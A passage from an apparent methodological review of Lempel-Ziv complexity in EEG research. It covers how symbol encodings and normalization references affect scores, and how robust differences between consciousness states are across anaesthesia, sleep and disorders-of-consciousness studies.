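This is like comparing a lightly smoothed signal with a heavily smoothed one. For the third to sixth samples of the example, the medians over three samples are 5, 3, 4 and 4, and the medians over five samples are 3, 4, 4 and 6. Writing 1 where the three-sample median is at least as large as the five-sample median, and 0 elsewhere, gives 1010. The original method with w = 5 compares the unsmoothed samples 3, 6, 1 and 4 with the same five-sample medians and gives 1100.

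The generalized version works much like a band-pass filter followed by a binary cut, so a researcher could instead filter the signal into bands and cut each one at its median. Median filters handle spikes better, while ordinary filters have sharper and better understood frequency limits. Both methods produce many values per channel, so the statistical analysis has to account for the larger number of tests. The study of high-voltage delta rhythms in people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder with large slow waves during wakefulness, used the generalized method to avoid the bias toward slow activity.

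### Scalp maps as symbols

All these encodings treat each electrode separately. Microstate analysis instead assigns one symbol to the voltages of all electrodes at each moment. A clustering algorithm first finds a few typical scalp voltage maps, often four. The researcher then labels each time point with the map it most resembles. The comparison normally ignores the voltages' overall strength and polarity, so a voltage pattern and the same pattern with all its signs reversed get the same label.

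Illustrating this requires more than one series, so the example series now comes from an electrode at the front of the head, and we add one electrode in the middle and one at the back. In map A, the values change evenly from front to back, so the middle value is halfway between the other two. In map B, the front and back values are equal and the middle value is different.

| Electrode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
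|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Back | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Map | A | A | B | B | A | A | A | B |

The string AABBAAAB records how the three voltages relate to each other, which no threshold on the front electrode alone can do. It does not record their size. The first and second time points both get an A, although their slopes run in opposite directions and one is three times as steep as the other.

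Multichannel LZ on binarized signals also combines electrodes, but each column of bits can take millions of possible values. Microstates reduce these to a handful of symbols by assigning every moment to one of the chosen maps, even when none fits well. The choice of maps therefore matters when comparing different brain states. If the clustering used only waking data, a map typical of sleep would have no symbol of its own, and the sleep recording would consist of poor matches.

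Maps also last for many samples, which limits the complexity of the string. Suppose there are four maps, each lasting 80 milliseconds on average, or 20 samples at 250 samples a second. The map changes at 5 per cent of steps, and each change leads to one of three other maps. The entropy rate is then at most

H(0.05) + 0.05 × log₂(3) ≈ 0.37 bits per symbol,

whereas four equally likely symbols in random order would have 2 bits. Most of the 0.37 bits reflect when the maps change, and less than a quarter reflect which map comes next. LZ of the full string is therefore mainly a measure of how long and how regularly the maps last. *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* also examines jump sequences, which count each run of the same map only once. AABBAAAB becomes ABAB, and the result depends only on the order of the maps.

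The rank order of channels can also serve as a spatial symbol. Zozor and colleagues simulated three channels with 2,500 samples of chaotic activity followed by 2,500 samples of random noise, and encoded the rank order of the three values at each moment. In windows of 500 samples, permutation LZ separated chaos from noise without overlap, whether the channels influenced each other strongly or weakly. A binary cut at 0.5 separated them only when the influence was strong. This is good evidence for three channels, but the number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of channels. Twenty-five electrodes have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orders, so hardly any would occur twice.

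### The cost in recording length

LZ relies on repeated words, which become rarer as the alphabet grows. An alphabet of α symbols allows α^k different words of length k. For words of five symbols, that is 32 with a binary alphabet, 1,024 with quartiles, and more than 33 million with 32 bins.

Ordinal patterns allow fewer distinct words than their alphabet size implies, because successive patterns overlap. Once the order of d samples is known, the next pattern keeps all but the oldest of them, and the new sample can take only d positions among the rest. The number of possible words of k symbols is therefore d! × d^(k−1) instead of (d!)^k. This count holds for a delay of τ = 1. With a longer delay, patterns overlap only with those τ samples later, so the reduction does not apply to neighbouring symbols.

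In a long random string, the average LZ word has about log(n)/log(α) symbols. The last column of the table gives this length for a string of 2,500 symbols, or ten seconds of signal at 250 samples a second.

| Encoding | Symbols | Possible words of five symbols | Average word in 2,500 random symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cut | 2 | 32 | 11.3 |
| Quartiles | 4 | 1,024 | 5.6 |
| Ordinal patterns, d = 3 | 6 | 486 | at least 7.1 |
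| Ordinal patterns, d = 4 | 24 | 6,144 | at least 5.6 |
| Ordinal patterns, d = 5 | 120 | 75,000 | at least 4.9 |
| 32 bins | 32 | 33,554,432 | 2.3 |

The parser would need 2,500², or 6.25 million, samples to find words of 11.3 symbols in random quartile data, and recording them would take almost seven hours. Real EEG requires fewer because successive samples tend to stay in the same bin or move to an adjacent one. But repeats are hardest to find in the irregular stretches that distinguish a complex signal from a simple one.

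Zozor and colleagues warn that when a string is short for its alphabet, the word count is likely to be close to the number of symbols in the string unless the signal is constant or periodic. In the example, BCDEAA has six symbols and six words. If the count is near this limit in both waking and sleep, the difference between them shrinks for a reason unrelated to physiology. Dividing by a reference value for the larger alphabet changes the scale but cannot restore the lost difference.

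Borowska gives practical limits for ordinal patterns of length d. The number of possible patterns, d!, should not exceed the number of patterns in the window, and the recommended lengths are d = 4 for at least 1,000 samples and d = 5 for at least 2,000. If averaging shortens the signal, (d + 1)! should not exceed the number of remaining samples. Mateos and colleagues used values of d from 3 to 6, and their seizure analysis used 625-sample windows. With d = 6 there are 720 possible patterns, so a window of that size cannot contain all of them.

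Fine amplitude bins can run into the same limit. The study of ambiguous tones compressed 500-millisecond windows that advanced in 2-millisecond steps. If that step was one sample, each window had 250 samples for 32 symbols, and in random data the average word would be only 1.6 symbols long. Microstate jump sequences are short because they record only changes of map. If each map lasts 80 milliseconds, ten seconds of EEG contain only about 125 jumps, and a string of 2,500 jumps would take 200 seconds.

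Longer windows contain more repeats, but brain activity can change markedly within a minute as someone falls asleep or goes under anaesthesia. A binary string from a ten-second window describes the signal more crudely than a string with more symbols, but it contains enough repeats for the parser to count.

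## How does the choice of symbols affect normalization?

The raw word count depends on the order of the symbols, the length of the string, the share of ones and the size of the alphabet. Researchers therefore divide the count by a reference value, and the choice of reference determines which of these influences remain in the result. The table lists the five references in use.

| Reference value | What dividing by it removes | What remains |
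|---|---|---|
| n/log₂(n) | Most of the effect of length | Share of ones, order of symbols |
| n × H(p)/log₂(n) | Most of the effect of length, share of ones | Order of symbols |
| Word count after shuffling the symbols | Length, share of ones | Order of symbols |
| Word count after shuffling the signal and symbolizing it afresh | Length, limits built into the encoding and usually the distribution of values | Order of samples |
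| Word count of phase-randomized surrogates | Length, power spectrum | Everything the spectrum does not determine |

Normalizing by n/log₂(n) is still common. *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness* applies this formula to EEG envelopes binarized at their median, and *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* applies it to voltages binarized at their median, in segments of 4,096 samples. Nagarajan, Szczepanski and Wajnryb, in *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity*, note that the formula assumes a source entropy of one bit. Binarizing at the median guarantees this, so neither study needs to correct for the share of ones.

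### Random strings with unequal shares

Other cuts can break that assumption. The table shows the value that normalized LZ approaches as the string grows, if each symbol is an independent toss of a biased coin. For each share of ones, it also gives an example of a cut on Gaussian noise that produces that share.

| Share of ones | Example of a cut | H(p) | Using n/log₂(n) | Using n × H(p)/log₂(n) | Using a shuffled copy |
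|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Voltage at its median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.456 | Hilbert amplitude at its mean | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.105 | Voltage at the mean Hilbert amplitude | 0.485 | 0.485 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Voltage at 1.64 standard deviations above its mean | 0.286 | 0.286 | 1 | 1 |

These random binary strings have no pattern in the order of their symbols, but normalizing by n/log₂(n) alone makes the string with a 0.105 share of ones look about half as complex as a fair coin. Dividing by the entropy term as well restores the value to 1. Dividing the string's complexity by that of a shuffled copy also gives 1, because the copy is another random string with the same share of ones. At a share of 0.456, the correction is only 0.6 per cent, too small to matter in most studies.

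### When the share itself changes

Correcting for the share of ones can remove a real effect. Suppose a drug makes the bursts in a channel rarer and larger, and the researcher binarizes the Hilbert amplitude at its mean. The share of ones falls from 0.456 to 0.10. If the symbols are in random order in both states, normalizing by n/log₂(n) gives 0.99 before the drug and 0.47 after it. Including the entropy term or normalizing by a shuffled sequence gives 1 in both states, so the scores no longer show the only difference between the states.

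The correction can also give different values to two strings whose uncorrected values are equal. For example, suppose one random string has 10.5 per cent ones, and another has equal numbers of zeros and ones but switches between them at only 10.5 per cent of steps, at random. Both have an entropy rate of 0.485 bits per symbol, so normalizing by n/log₂(n) gives the same value for both. After correction, the first has a value of 1 and the second 0.485.

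Whether to correct for the share of ones, p, depends on the question. The uncorrected value estimates how unpredictable each new symbol is, whether because of p or because of how the ones are arranged. The corrected value compares this estimate with the maximum possible for that p. Reporting both values along with p lets readers see whether a drug changed how often ones occur or how they are arranged. A median cut needs no correction because it has already removed any change in p.

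### Whole string or one channel at a time

Normalizing multichannel LZ also requires choosing whether to shuffle symbols across channels or within them. Schartner and colleagues shuffled the entire string, so symbols could move between electrodes. They chose a shuffle over the analytic reference used in the perturbational complexity index (PCI) because they wanted the same data in random order to score exactly 1. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* instead describes shuffling each row of the binary table separately, which preserves each channel's proportion of ones.

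Shuffling the whole string and shuffling each channel's row separately give the same normalized LZ if every channel has the same share of ones, as after a median cut. Suppose that one channel has a share of 0.1 and another a share of 0.5, with both in random order. Shuffling the whole string gives a share of 0.3 throughout, with a source entropy of 0.88 bits. The original data have an entropy rate of (0.47 + 1)/2, or 0.73 bits, because each symbol's position identifies its channel. For a long string, normalized LZ is therefore 0.73/0.88, or 0.83, with the whole-string shuffle and 1 with the row shuffle.

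In the long run, shuffling the whole string cannot give a higher normalized value than shuffling within each channel, because the average of the channels' entropies cannot exceed the entropy of their average share of ones. If anaesthesia made a few channels bursty and left the rest unchanged, this alone could lower Schartner and colleagues' score. The effect is probably smaller with many channels. In a random string of 62,500 symbols, the average word is about 16 symbols long, shorter than one column of 25 channels, so the parser can only partly exploit the differences between channels.

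Both shuffles also destroy the relations between channels. A score below 1 can therefore mean that the activity is predictable over time, that the channels resemble each other, or both. Shuffling whole columns would keep the channels' simultaneous patterns, so the score would reflect only the order in time.

One shuffle can be enough for a long string. Schartner and colleagues shuffled the same string 50 times and found that the word count varied by less than 0.002 per cent of its mean. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* averages over 50 shuffles, as does *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*, a rat study that parsed each channel separately. Averaging is more useful for single-channel strings because they are shorter and their counts vary more.

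### Shuffling the signal instead of the symbols

In the ketamine trial in veterans, Murphy and colleagues took their reference from a shuffled version of the original EEG signal. With a median or mean threshold, this is equivalent to shuffling the symbols, because shuffling doesn't change the threshold and so each sample keeps its symbol.

With the Hilbert amplitude, normalizing by a shuffled signal differs from normalizing by shuffled symbols if the signal is shuffled before the transform. The transform combines samples from different times, so the shuffled signal has different amplitudes and can have a different share of ones. Its neighbouring amplitudes are also correlated, as they are for white noise, so the reference string is not fully random and has fewer words. White noise would therefore score 1 against a shuffled signal but less than 1 against shuffled symbols.

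The trial's description is ambiguous about the cut, so either case could apply. This matters mainly for the level of the trial's values, because the trial used the same method for the ketamine and midazolam recordings.

### Larger alphabets

For an alphabet of α symbols, the number of words in a string of length n is usually divided by n/log_α(n). A random string of quartile symbols has about twice as many words as a random binary string of the same length, so dividing by n/log₂(n) would give about 2 instead of 1. A value of 2 is correct as an entropy rate in bits per symbol, since four equally likely symbols carry two bits each. Using log₄ instead of log₂ rescales the maximum to 1.

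*Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* defines the base of the logarithm as the number of different symbols in the signal. This is harmless for its binary strings. But with 32 amplitude bins, a window that used only 30 of them would score 2 per cent higher than one that used all 32, for the same word count. It is safer to set the base to the number of symbols the encoding allows, whether or not they all appear in the window.

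The new base does not correct for unequal use of the symbols. In the earlier example of Gaussian noise divided into four bins of equal width, the middle two bins contained about 89 per cent of the samples. The source entropy is then 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so completely random data would tend to a score of 0.75, whereas dividing the same data at its quartiles would give a score of 1.

#### The limit for ordinal patterns

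The overlap between successive ordinal patterns also limits the complexity score. Pessa and Ribeiro (2019), in *Characterizing stochastic time series with ordinal networks*, show that only three of the six patterns of length three can follow any given one. For example, the pattern after three rising samples begins with the second and third of those samples, so it must start with a rise. Its new sample can lie above both, between them or below both, which gives three possible patterns. The other three patterns start with a fall, so they cannot come next.

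Each new symbol therefore adds at most log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, while the usual reference for six symbols assumes log₂(6), or 2.58 bits. As the string grows, the score cannot exceed log(3)/log(6), or about 0.61, however irregular the signal is. The limit becomes stricter for longer patterns:

| Pattern length d | Possible patterns | Possible successors | Highest long-run score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
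| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 0.34 |

White noise does not reach this limit because, as Pessa and Ribeiro found, one successor of each pattern is twice as likely as either of the other two. After pattern A, the fourth sample is equally likely to take any of four ranks among the first three. Two of these ranks put it below both the second and third samples, so D has a probability of one half, and A and B have a quarter each. The entropy is therefore 1.5 bits, which gives a score of at most 0.58.

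Mateos and colleagues state that permutation LZ, when correctly normalized, tends to the entropy rate of the ordinal patterns. For patterns of length three, a researcher can divide the word count by n/log₃(n) to put that rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher can instead shuffle the signal, encode it again and divide by the new word count, because the new patterns obey the same restriction on which pattern can follow which. White noise scores 1 by this second method. A series whose next sample was equally likely to fall above, between or below the last two would score at least 1.06.

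Shuffling the symbols does not work because it can put C after A, which no series of numbers can produce. The reference then has far more variety than any real signal could. If the patterns do not overlap, any pattern can follow any other, as Pessa and Ribeiro note, but the string is then only a third as long. A longer delay keeps the restriction but applies it to patterns separated by that delay.

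If every recording uses the same pattern length, the limit lowers all scores by the same factor and doesn't change the relative differences between states. It becomes misleading in comparisons between pattern lengths, or between permutation LZ and LZ with a median cut. If the score falls when the pattern length d increases from 3 to 4, the fall can come entirely from the normalization reference.

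### Why random strings can score above or below 1

The tables so far give limits for very long strings. Estevez-Rams and colleagues measured the finite-length error by simulating biased coins with 100,000 tosses each and averaging over 50 strings. The table shows their results normalized by n/log₂(n), and the same results divided by H(p).

| Share of ones | H(p) | Using n/log₂(n) | Using n × H(p)/log₂(n) |
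|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.017 | 1.017 |
| 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 1.004 |
| 1/16 | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.958 |
| 1/64 | 0.116 | 0.106 | 0.915 |

The entropy term is only an approximate correction, even for strings of 100,000 symbols. At that length, a random string in which one symbol in 64 is a 1 still scores 10 per cent lower than a fair-coin string. A shuffled copy has the same length and share of ones as the original, so it also corrects for this error, which is a good reason to prefer shuffling when ones are rare.

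Normalizing by a shuffled copy does not remove the finite-length error for strings that have some order. Estevez-Rams and colleagues tested a chaotic series with a known entropy rate of 0.583 bits, and its normalized LZ was 0.641 after 100,000 symbols. Dividing by 1.017, the value for a fair-coin sequence of the same length, lowers this only to 0.630, which is still 8 per cent too high.

*Properties of maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity strings* (Nunes, Estevez-Rams and colleagues, 2018) found that word counts can exceed the reference, n/log₂(n), at lengths up to at least a million symbols, which gives normalized values above 1. Such values also occur with real data, for which Estevez-Rams and colleagues cite *Analysis of biomedical signals by the Lempel-Ziv complexity* (Hu, Gao and Principe, 2006), a study of the effect of finite data size. Several papers nevertheless treat the reference as a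 ceiling. *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* describes it as the theoretical maximum, which would keep all normalized values between 0 and 1, and *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness* calls it an upper bound.

The lowest possible score also depends on the length of the string, n. A constant string has two words, and its score is that count divided by n/log₂(n). When n is 100, the divisor is about 15 and the score is 0.13. When n is 2,500, the score is 0.01. Short windows therefore have a narrower usable range.

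#### The most complex strings are not random

The LZ76 count of a shuffled copy isn't an upper bound either. Estevez-Rams and colleagues give a recipe for a string with the highest possible count. It starts with 0 and then 1, goes through all strings of length two in order, and appends each one that would form a new word. It then does the same for length three, length four, and so on. The result begins 0, 1, 00, 11, 000, 101.

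A short program can generate this string, so it is the opposite of random in Kolmogorov's sense. Yet it has more words than a typical random string of the same length. At 100,000 symbols, a string of fair coin flips had 88 per cent as many words. When Nunes and colleagues flipped 6 per cent of the symbols in such a string at random, the estimated entropy rate fell to 0.89 of its original value, so adding noise made the string less complex by this measure.

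Random strings have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity than strings built to avoid repeats for as long as possible, because they repeat some sequences by chance. A brain signal is unlikely to avoid repeats in this way, so it is unlikely to score far above its shuffled copy. But a score slightly above 1 is not necessarily a programming error.

Estevez-Rams and colleagues propose the maximal string as a reference because it keeps every score between 0 and 1. It gave a better estimate than n/log₂(n) for the chaotic series, 0.554 against a true value of 0.583, but a worse one for the biased coins. A fair coin scored 0.88, although most readers expect random data to score 1.

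All these problems get worse as the alphabet grows. Nunes and colleagues calculate that with 25 symbols, the correction term in Lempel and Ziv's upper bound may not fall to 0.1 until the string reaches a length of 10⁶⁰, compared with about 10⁵⁰ for a binary string. The functional MRI study *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* also repeated its analysis with three levels. These results had a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.79 with the mean-cut results, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the median cut. The study attributes the weaker agreement to LZ being less reliable on short strings when the alphabet is larger. Three levels also record different features of the signal, which may contribute to the difference.

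### Phase-randomized references

Shuffling destroys all order in time, including the rhythms that appear in the power spectrum. To test whether LZ measures anything beyond the spectrum, researchers compare the signal with phase-randomized surrogates. They make each surrogate by splitting the signal into waves with a Fourier transform, randomizing the waves' phases but keeping their amplitudes, and adding the waves back together.

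Li, Fabus and Sleigh (2022), in *Brain Complexities and Anesthesia*, recommend generating a few dozen to a few hundred surrogates and dividing the signal's LZ by their average LZ. The method assumes a stationary signal, so they advise using segments of about 2 to 10 seconds. They report that anaesthesia usually still lowers LZ after this normalization, often significantly, but by less than it lowers unnormalized LZ. Schartner and colleagues found no major change in their propofol results when they used phase-randomized references. They randomized the phases of each channel separately, which also removes synchrony between channels. Their corrected values can therefore still reflect ordinary correlations between electrodes.

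#### Why the cut matters

Phase randomization preserves the signal's spectrum, but the Lempel-Ziv algorithm parses the string produced by thresholding, which is a nonlinear step. The surrogate is a sum of many waves with random phases, so its values tend to have a Gaussian distribution even if the original's did not, and this change can alter the string.

In *Phase-randomized surrogates can produce spurious identifications of non-random structure*, Rapp, Albano and colleagues (1994) tested surrogates on random numbers from radioactive decay. Tests with shuffled surrogates correctly identified the data as random, as did tests with Gaussian-scaled surrogates, which are phase-randomized but also retain the original distribution of values. Tests with ordinary phase-randomized surrogates gave what the paper calls a dramatic and totally spurious identification of structure.

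A mean cut can make data look more orderly than their surrogates even when the data contain no order. For the independent exponential values in the earlier example, normalized LZ tends to 0.95. Their surrogates have nearly symmetric values, so about half lie above the mean and normalized LZ tends to 1. A median cut avoids this particular error because half the symbols are ones in both the data and the surrogates.

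Nagarajan and colleagues show that a median cut is not always enough. They simulated a process in which each sample is 0.8 times the previous one, minus 0.5 times the one before that, plus fresh noise. The noise was Gaussian in one version and log-normal in the other, which means mostly small values with occasional large positive ones. Both versions are linear and have the same autocorrelation function. The researchers generated 100 series of 4,096 samples for each version and cut them at the median.

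LZ was significantly lower with log-normal noise than with Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise, LZ did not differ significantly between the series and their surrogates, which is correct for a linear process. With log-normal noise, LZ did differ significantly between the series and all three kinds of surrogate tested, which were ordinary phase-randomized surrogates and two kinds that also retain the distribution of values. Someone analyzing these data as a real recording could have concluded that the process was nonlinear.

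The likely reason is that each large shock sets off the same response. The signal stays high for about two samples and then swings below its usual level, so similar words recur after every shock. Randomizing the phases preserves the spectrum but spreads the shocks over the whole series, which removes the repeated words.

This result also qualifies the argument of Montoya and colleagues that LZ may add little to autocorrelation, because the two signals here have identical autocorrelation but different LZ. The difference is real, but it comes from the distribution of the noise and is not evidence of nonlinear dynamics.

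Phase randomization breaks up bursts, which can change the share of ones in a string made by thresholding the Hilbert amplitude. A channel with a share of 0.10 may have surrogates with a share near 0.456. The ratio of their word counts then reflects differences in both the share of ones and the order of the symbols. Dividing each count by the count for a shuffled copy of the same string before comparing them would separate the two effects.

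#### Comparing two corrected states

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2020) show in *Decomposing spectral and phasic differences in non-linear features between datasets* that correcting each state by its own surrogates and then comparing the results can fail. They built pairs of signals with different spectra but identical phases, so that any difference in LZ within a pair was due to the spectrum. In many cases, they still found an effect beyond that of the spectrum when they compared the corrected values.

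Suppose two such signals have 60 and 80 Lempel-Ziv words, and their phase-randomized surrogates have 100 and 140. Subtracting the surrogate counts gives −40 and −60, so the signals appear to differ in more than their spectra. Dividing by them gives 0.60 and 0.57, which creates the same false impression. This happens because the effect of a spectrum on LZ complexity depends on the accompanying phases, and random phases are not typical of the data.

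Mediano and colleagues therefore exchange phases between real recordings instead of inventing random ones. They compare three situations:

1. Each recording gets the phases of another recording from the same condition. The change in LZ measures the interaction between phases and spectrum.
2. Each recording gets phases from both conditions pooled together. The further change measures the effect of the conditions' different phases.
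3. The difference in LZ that still remains between the conditions is due to their spectra.

The spectral, phase and interaction effects add up to the total difference in LZ. Mediano and colleagues applied the method to MEG from 131 people, comparing rest with a simple task that required participants to respond or withhold a response. They binarized each channel at its mean, in windows of about four seconds. During the task, LZ fell in frontal regions and rose elsewhere, and the spectral effect accounted for about 7.5 of the 8 units of difference. The phase and interaction effects were smaller and in the opposite direction, increasing LZ in frontal regions and decreasing it elsewhere.

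Removing the influence of the spectrum is not always desirable. Li and colleagues note that slow waves may disrupt the flow of information in the brain under anaesthesia. If so, the change in the spectrum helps explain the loss of consciousness, and a phase-randomized reference would discard it. The reference is suitable for testing what LZ adds to the spectrum, but it can mislead researchers who want to know how much brain activity changes.

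## Do differences between states of consciousness survive a change of scheme?

Most studies find that LZ falls when people lose consciousness, whichever scheme they use. This is weak evidence that the scheme is unimportant, because the studies also differ in their participants, drugs, electrodes and filters. A direct test is to apply two schemes to the same recordings and compare the differences in LZ they give between states such as waking and sleep.

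Two schemes can agree in one respect and disagree in another. Suppose a researcher records three people awake and asleep, and computes LZ with schemes A and B:

| Person | A, awake | A, asleep | B, awake | B, asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Average LZ is lower in sleep than in waking with both schemes, but the difference is 0.08 with scheme A and 0.03 with scheme B. The third person's LZ falls in sleep with scheme A but rises slightly with scheme B. With scheme A, a cut-off of 0.86 separates every waking value from every sleeping value. With scheme B, the same cut-off would classify every value as sleep, and no other cut-off would separate the two states without error.

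### Anaesthesia

*Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* reports on 60 healthy volunteers at three centers. Half stayed awake as controls. The other half received propofol until they stopped responding to spoken commands, then inhaled isoflurane, another anaesthetic, for three hours. The researchers selected two-minute stretches of EEG from 21 electrodes, filtered them to 0.5–30 Hz, and computed multichannel LZ using the mean Hilbert amplitude as the binarization threshold.

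LZ fell when the volunteers lost consciousness and fell further under isoflurane. Near the end of the three hours, it was 0.258 lower than at rest before the anaesthetic (95 per cent confidence interval 0.231 to 0.285). In the last two minutes before the volunteers responded again, it had returned to its original level. In the controls, LZ did not differ between the seven resting recordings.

The researchers repeated the analysis with other thresholds and other ways of generating the shuffled reference, and found similar changes between states. This is good evidence that the direction of the difference does not depend on using the mean Hilbert amplitude as the threshold. It is weaker evidence about the size of the difference, because the results for the alternatives are in a supplementary figure and the main text gives no estimates for them. Drops of 0.15 and 0.25, for example, could look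 similar in direction and timing.

The choice of recordings may also partly explain why the schemes agreed. Six volunteers showed burst suppression, a sign of deep anaesthesia in which bursts of activity alternate with nearly flat stretches. The researchers replaced these periods with two minutes of continuous activity from the same volunteers. The replacement was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the kind of signal in which mean and median cuts should differ most.

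The researchers also computed permutation entropy from the same recordings, using ordinal patterns of five samples spaced 16 milliseconds apart as symbols. Under isoflurane, permutation entropy fell by 0.160 at the front of the head and by 0.110 at the back, and LZ also fell. But when the volunteers first lost consciousness, LZ and frontal permutation entropy fell, while posterior permutation entropy did not change significantly. Just before recovery, LZ had returned to its original level, but frontal permutation entropy was 0.036 above its own.

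These differences could have causes other than the symbols. Permutation entropy ignores the order in which the patterns occur, and the researchers computed it separately for each electrode, whereas their LZ combined all 21. Still, the two measures agree on the largest contrast and disagree on smaller ones.

#### Seven volunteers, one at a time

In their propofol study, Schartner and colleagues calculated Cohen's d for each volunteer by dividing the difference between two states by the standard deviation across ten-second segments. They regarded values above 0.8 as substantial. These values describe how clearly one person's segments differ between states, so they are not comparable with an effect size calculated across people.

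The table shows how many of the seven volunteers had a substantial drop in each measure from the lighter state to the deeper one. Besides LZ, it includes amplitude coalition entropy, which uses the same matrix of zeros and ones as LZ, and synchrony coalition entropy, which uses symbols based on phase.

| Comparison | LZ | Amplitude coalition entropy | Synchrony coalition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
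| Rest to mild sedation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mild sedation to loss of consciousness | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Rest to loss of consciousness | 6 | 6 | 5 |

From rest to loss of consciousness, all three measures fell in all seven volunteers, although not every drop was substantial. The measures differed more under mild sedation. LZ more often dropped substantially at the start of sedation, and the two entropies when the volunteers stopped responding. LZ and amplitude coalition entropy use the same symbols, so the difference between them must come from what they count. Since measures can differ this much with the same symbols, a difference of this size between two schemes would not be remarkable, and with seven volunteers it could also be due to chance.

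Volunteers with a large relative drop in LZ also tended to have a large drop in the two entropies, with correlations above 0.75. With seven volunteers, a correlation of that size is only just significant.

The article's robustness checks vary the parser, the reference value, the number of electrodes (from 5 to 100) and the segment length (from 0.2 to 20 seconds), but not the threshold. The group results stayed broadly the same. For one volunteer, however, LZ was significantly lower under anaesthesia only when the segments lasted at least two seconds. A choice that hardly affects the group results can therefore change an individual's result, which matters if doctors want to use LZ to assess a single patient.

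### Rank order against a median cut

Liu and colleagues compared two schemes on a harder problem than anaesthesia, disorders of consciousness. They recorded EEG from 14 minimally conscious patients and 11 in a vegetative state, all at least a month after a brain injury. They based each diagnosis on the best of five examinations in one week with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which scores responses such as following an object or obeying a command. They then computed single-channel LZ twice, once after binarizing the signal at its median and once from ordinal patterns of three samples, and averaged each measure over all electrodes.

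| | Median cut | Ordinal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 0.395 ± 0.037 | 0.913 ± 0.027 |
| Minimally conscious | 0.269 ± 0.064 | 0.857 ± 0.036 |
| Vegetative state | 0.212 ± 0.042 | 0.806 ± 0.039 |
| p-value, minimally conscious against vegetative | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| Correlation with the patients' behavioral scores | 0.24 | 0.54 |

Both schemes put the three groups in the same order and clearly separated healthy people from minimally conscious patients. Only permutation LZ significantly separated the two patient groups and correlated significantly with the patients' behavior. The article's abstract nevertheless states that both measures distinguished all three groups.

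The gap between the schemes looks larger in the two p-values than in the group averages. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the patient groups differ by about 1.0 standard deviation with the median cut and 1.4 with ordinal patterns. An ordinary t-test on the median-cut figures would give a p-value of about 0.02, or about 0.05 after correction for three comparisons. Liu and colleagues used a rank-based test, which can give a quite different result if a few patients have extreme values. Permutation LZ probably did better in this sample, but the median cut did not miss the contrast altogether.

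The correlations are also uncertain because there were so few patients. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 0.18 to 0.77 for permutation LZ and −0.17 to 0.58 for the median cut. The statistical methods include no test of the difference between the two correlations.

The table also shows why percentage changes are a poor way to compare schemes. Minimally conscious patients scored 32 per cent below healthy controls with the median cut and 6 per cent below them with ordinal patterns. Vegetative patients scored 21 per cent below minimally conscious patients with the median cut and 6 per cent below them with ordinal patterns. Ordinal patterns still separated the patients better, because the ordinal values varied less within each group.

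Liu and colleagues attribute permutation LZ's advantage to fast activity, which the median cut misses when slow waves are large. They did not test a binary string that records only whether the signal rises or falls, so the result does not show that patients' recordings need more than two symbols. Any muscle artefacts that remained after cleaning would also affect permutation LZ more than the median cut.

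#### Children with unusual brain rhythms

Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness across diverse regimes*, compared many measures in children who were awake or in non-REM sleep. They chose two rare genetic conditions in which brain rhythms lack their usual link to consciousness. Children with Angelman syndrome have large slow waves even when awake, and children with Dup15q syndrome have fast rhythms that can persist in sleep. The analysis included 34 children with Angelman syndrome, 11 with Dup15q and 37 with typical development.

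The researchers put every measure on a common scale by dividing it by its standard deviation across all the recordings. They then estimated how much each measure changed from waking to sleep in the children with Angelman syndrome. Negative values mean that the measure was lower in sleep.

| Measure | What it uses | Change in sleep |
|---|---|---|
| LZ | Median cut | −0.42 |
| Context tree weighting | Median cut | −0.44 |
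| Modified multiscale entropy | Voltages, without symbols | −0.43 |
| Permutation entropy, delay 8 ms | Ordinal patterns | −1.09 |
| Permutation entropy, delay 16 ms | Ordinal patterns | −0.68 |
| Permutation entropy, delay 32 ms | Ordinal patterns | −0.57 |
| Permutation entropy, delay 64 ms | Ordinal patterns | −1.56 |
| Permutation entropy, delay 128 ms | Ordinal patterns | 0.03 |

Context tree weighting also estimates the entropy rate of a string. It predicts each symbol from a varying number of earlier ones, and in simulations it is more accurate than LZ. On strings made with the same median cut, it gave almost exactly the same contrast as LZ. Ordinal patterns, which replace the median cut rather than the estimator, gave anything from no contrast to one nearly four times as large, depending on the delay.

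The researchers assign 2 to 5 Hz to the delay of 64 milliseconds and 1 to 2.5 Hz to the delay of 128 milliseconds. Switching from the shorter delay to the longer one removed the contrast, even though the alphabet and the pattern length stayed the same. A claim that ordinal patterns are more sensitive than a median cut is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the delay.

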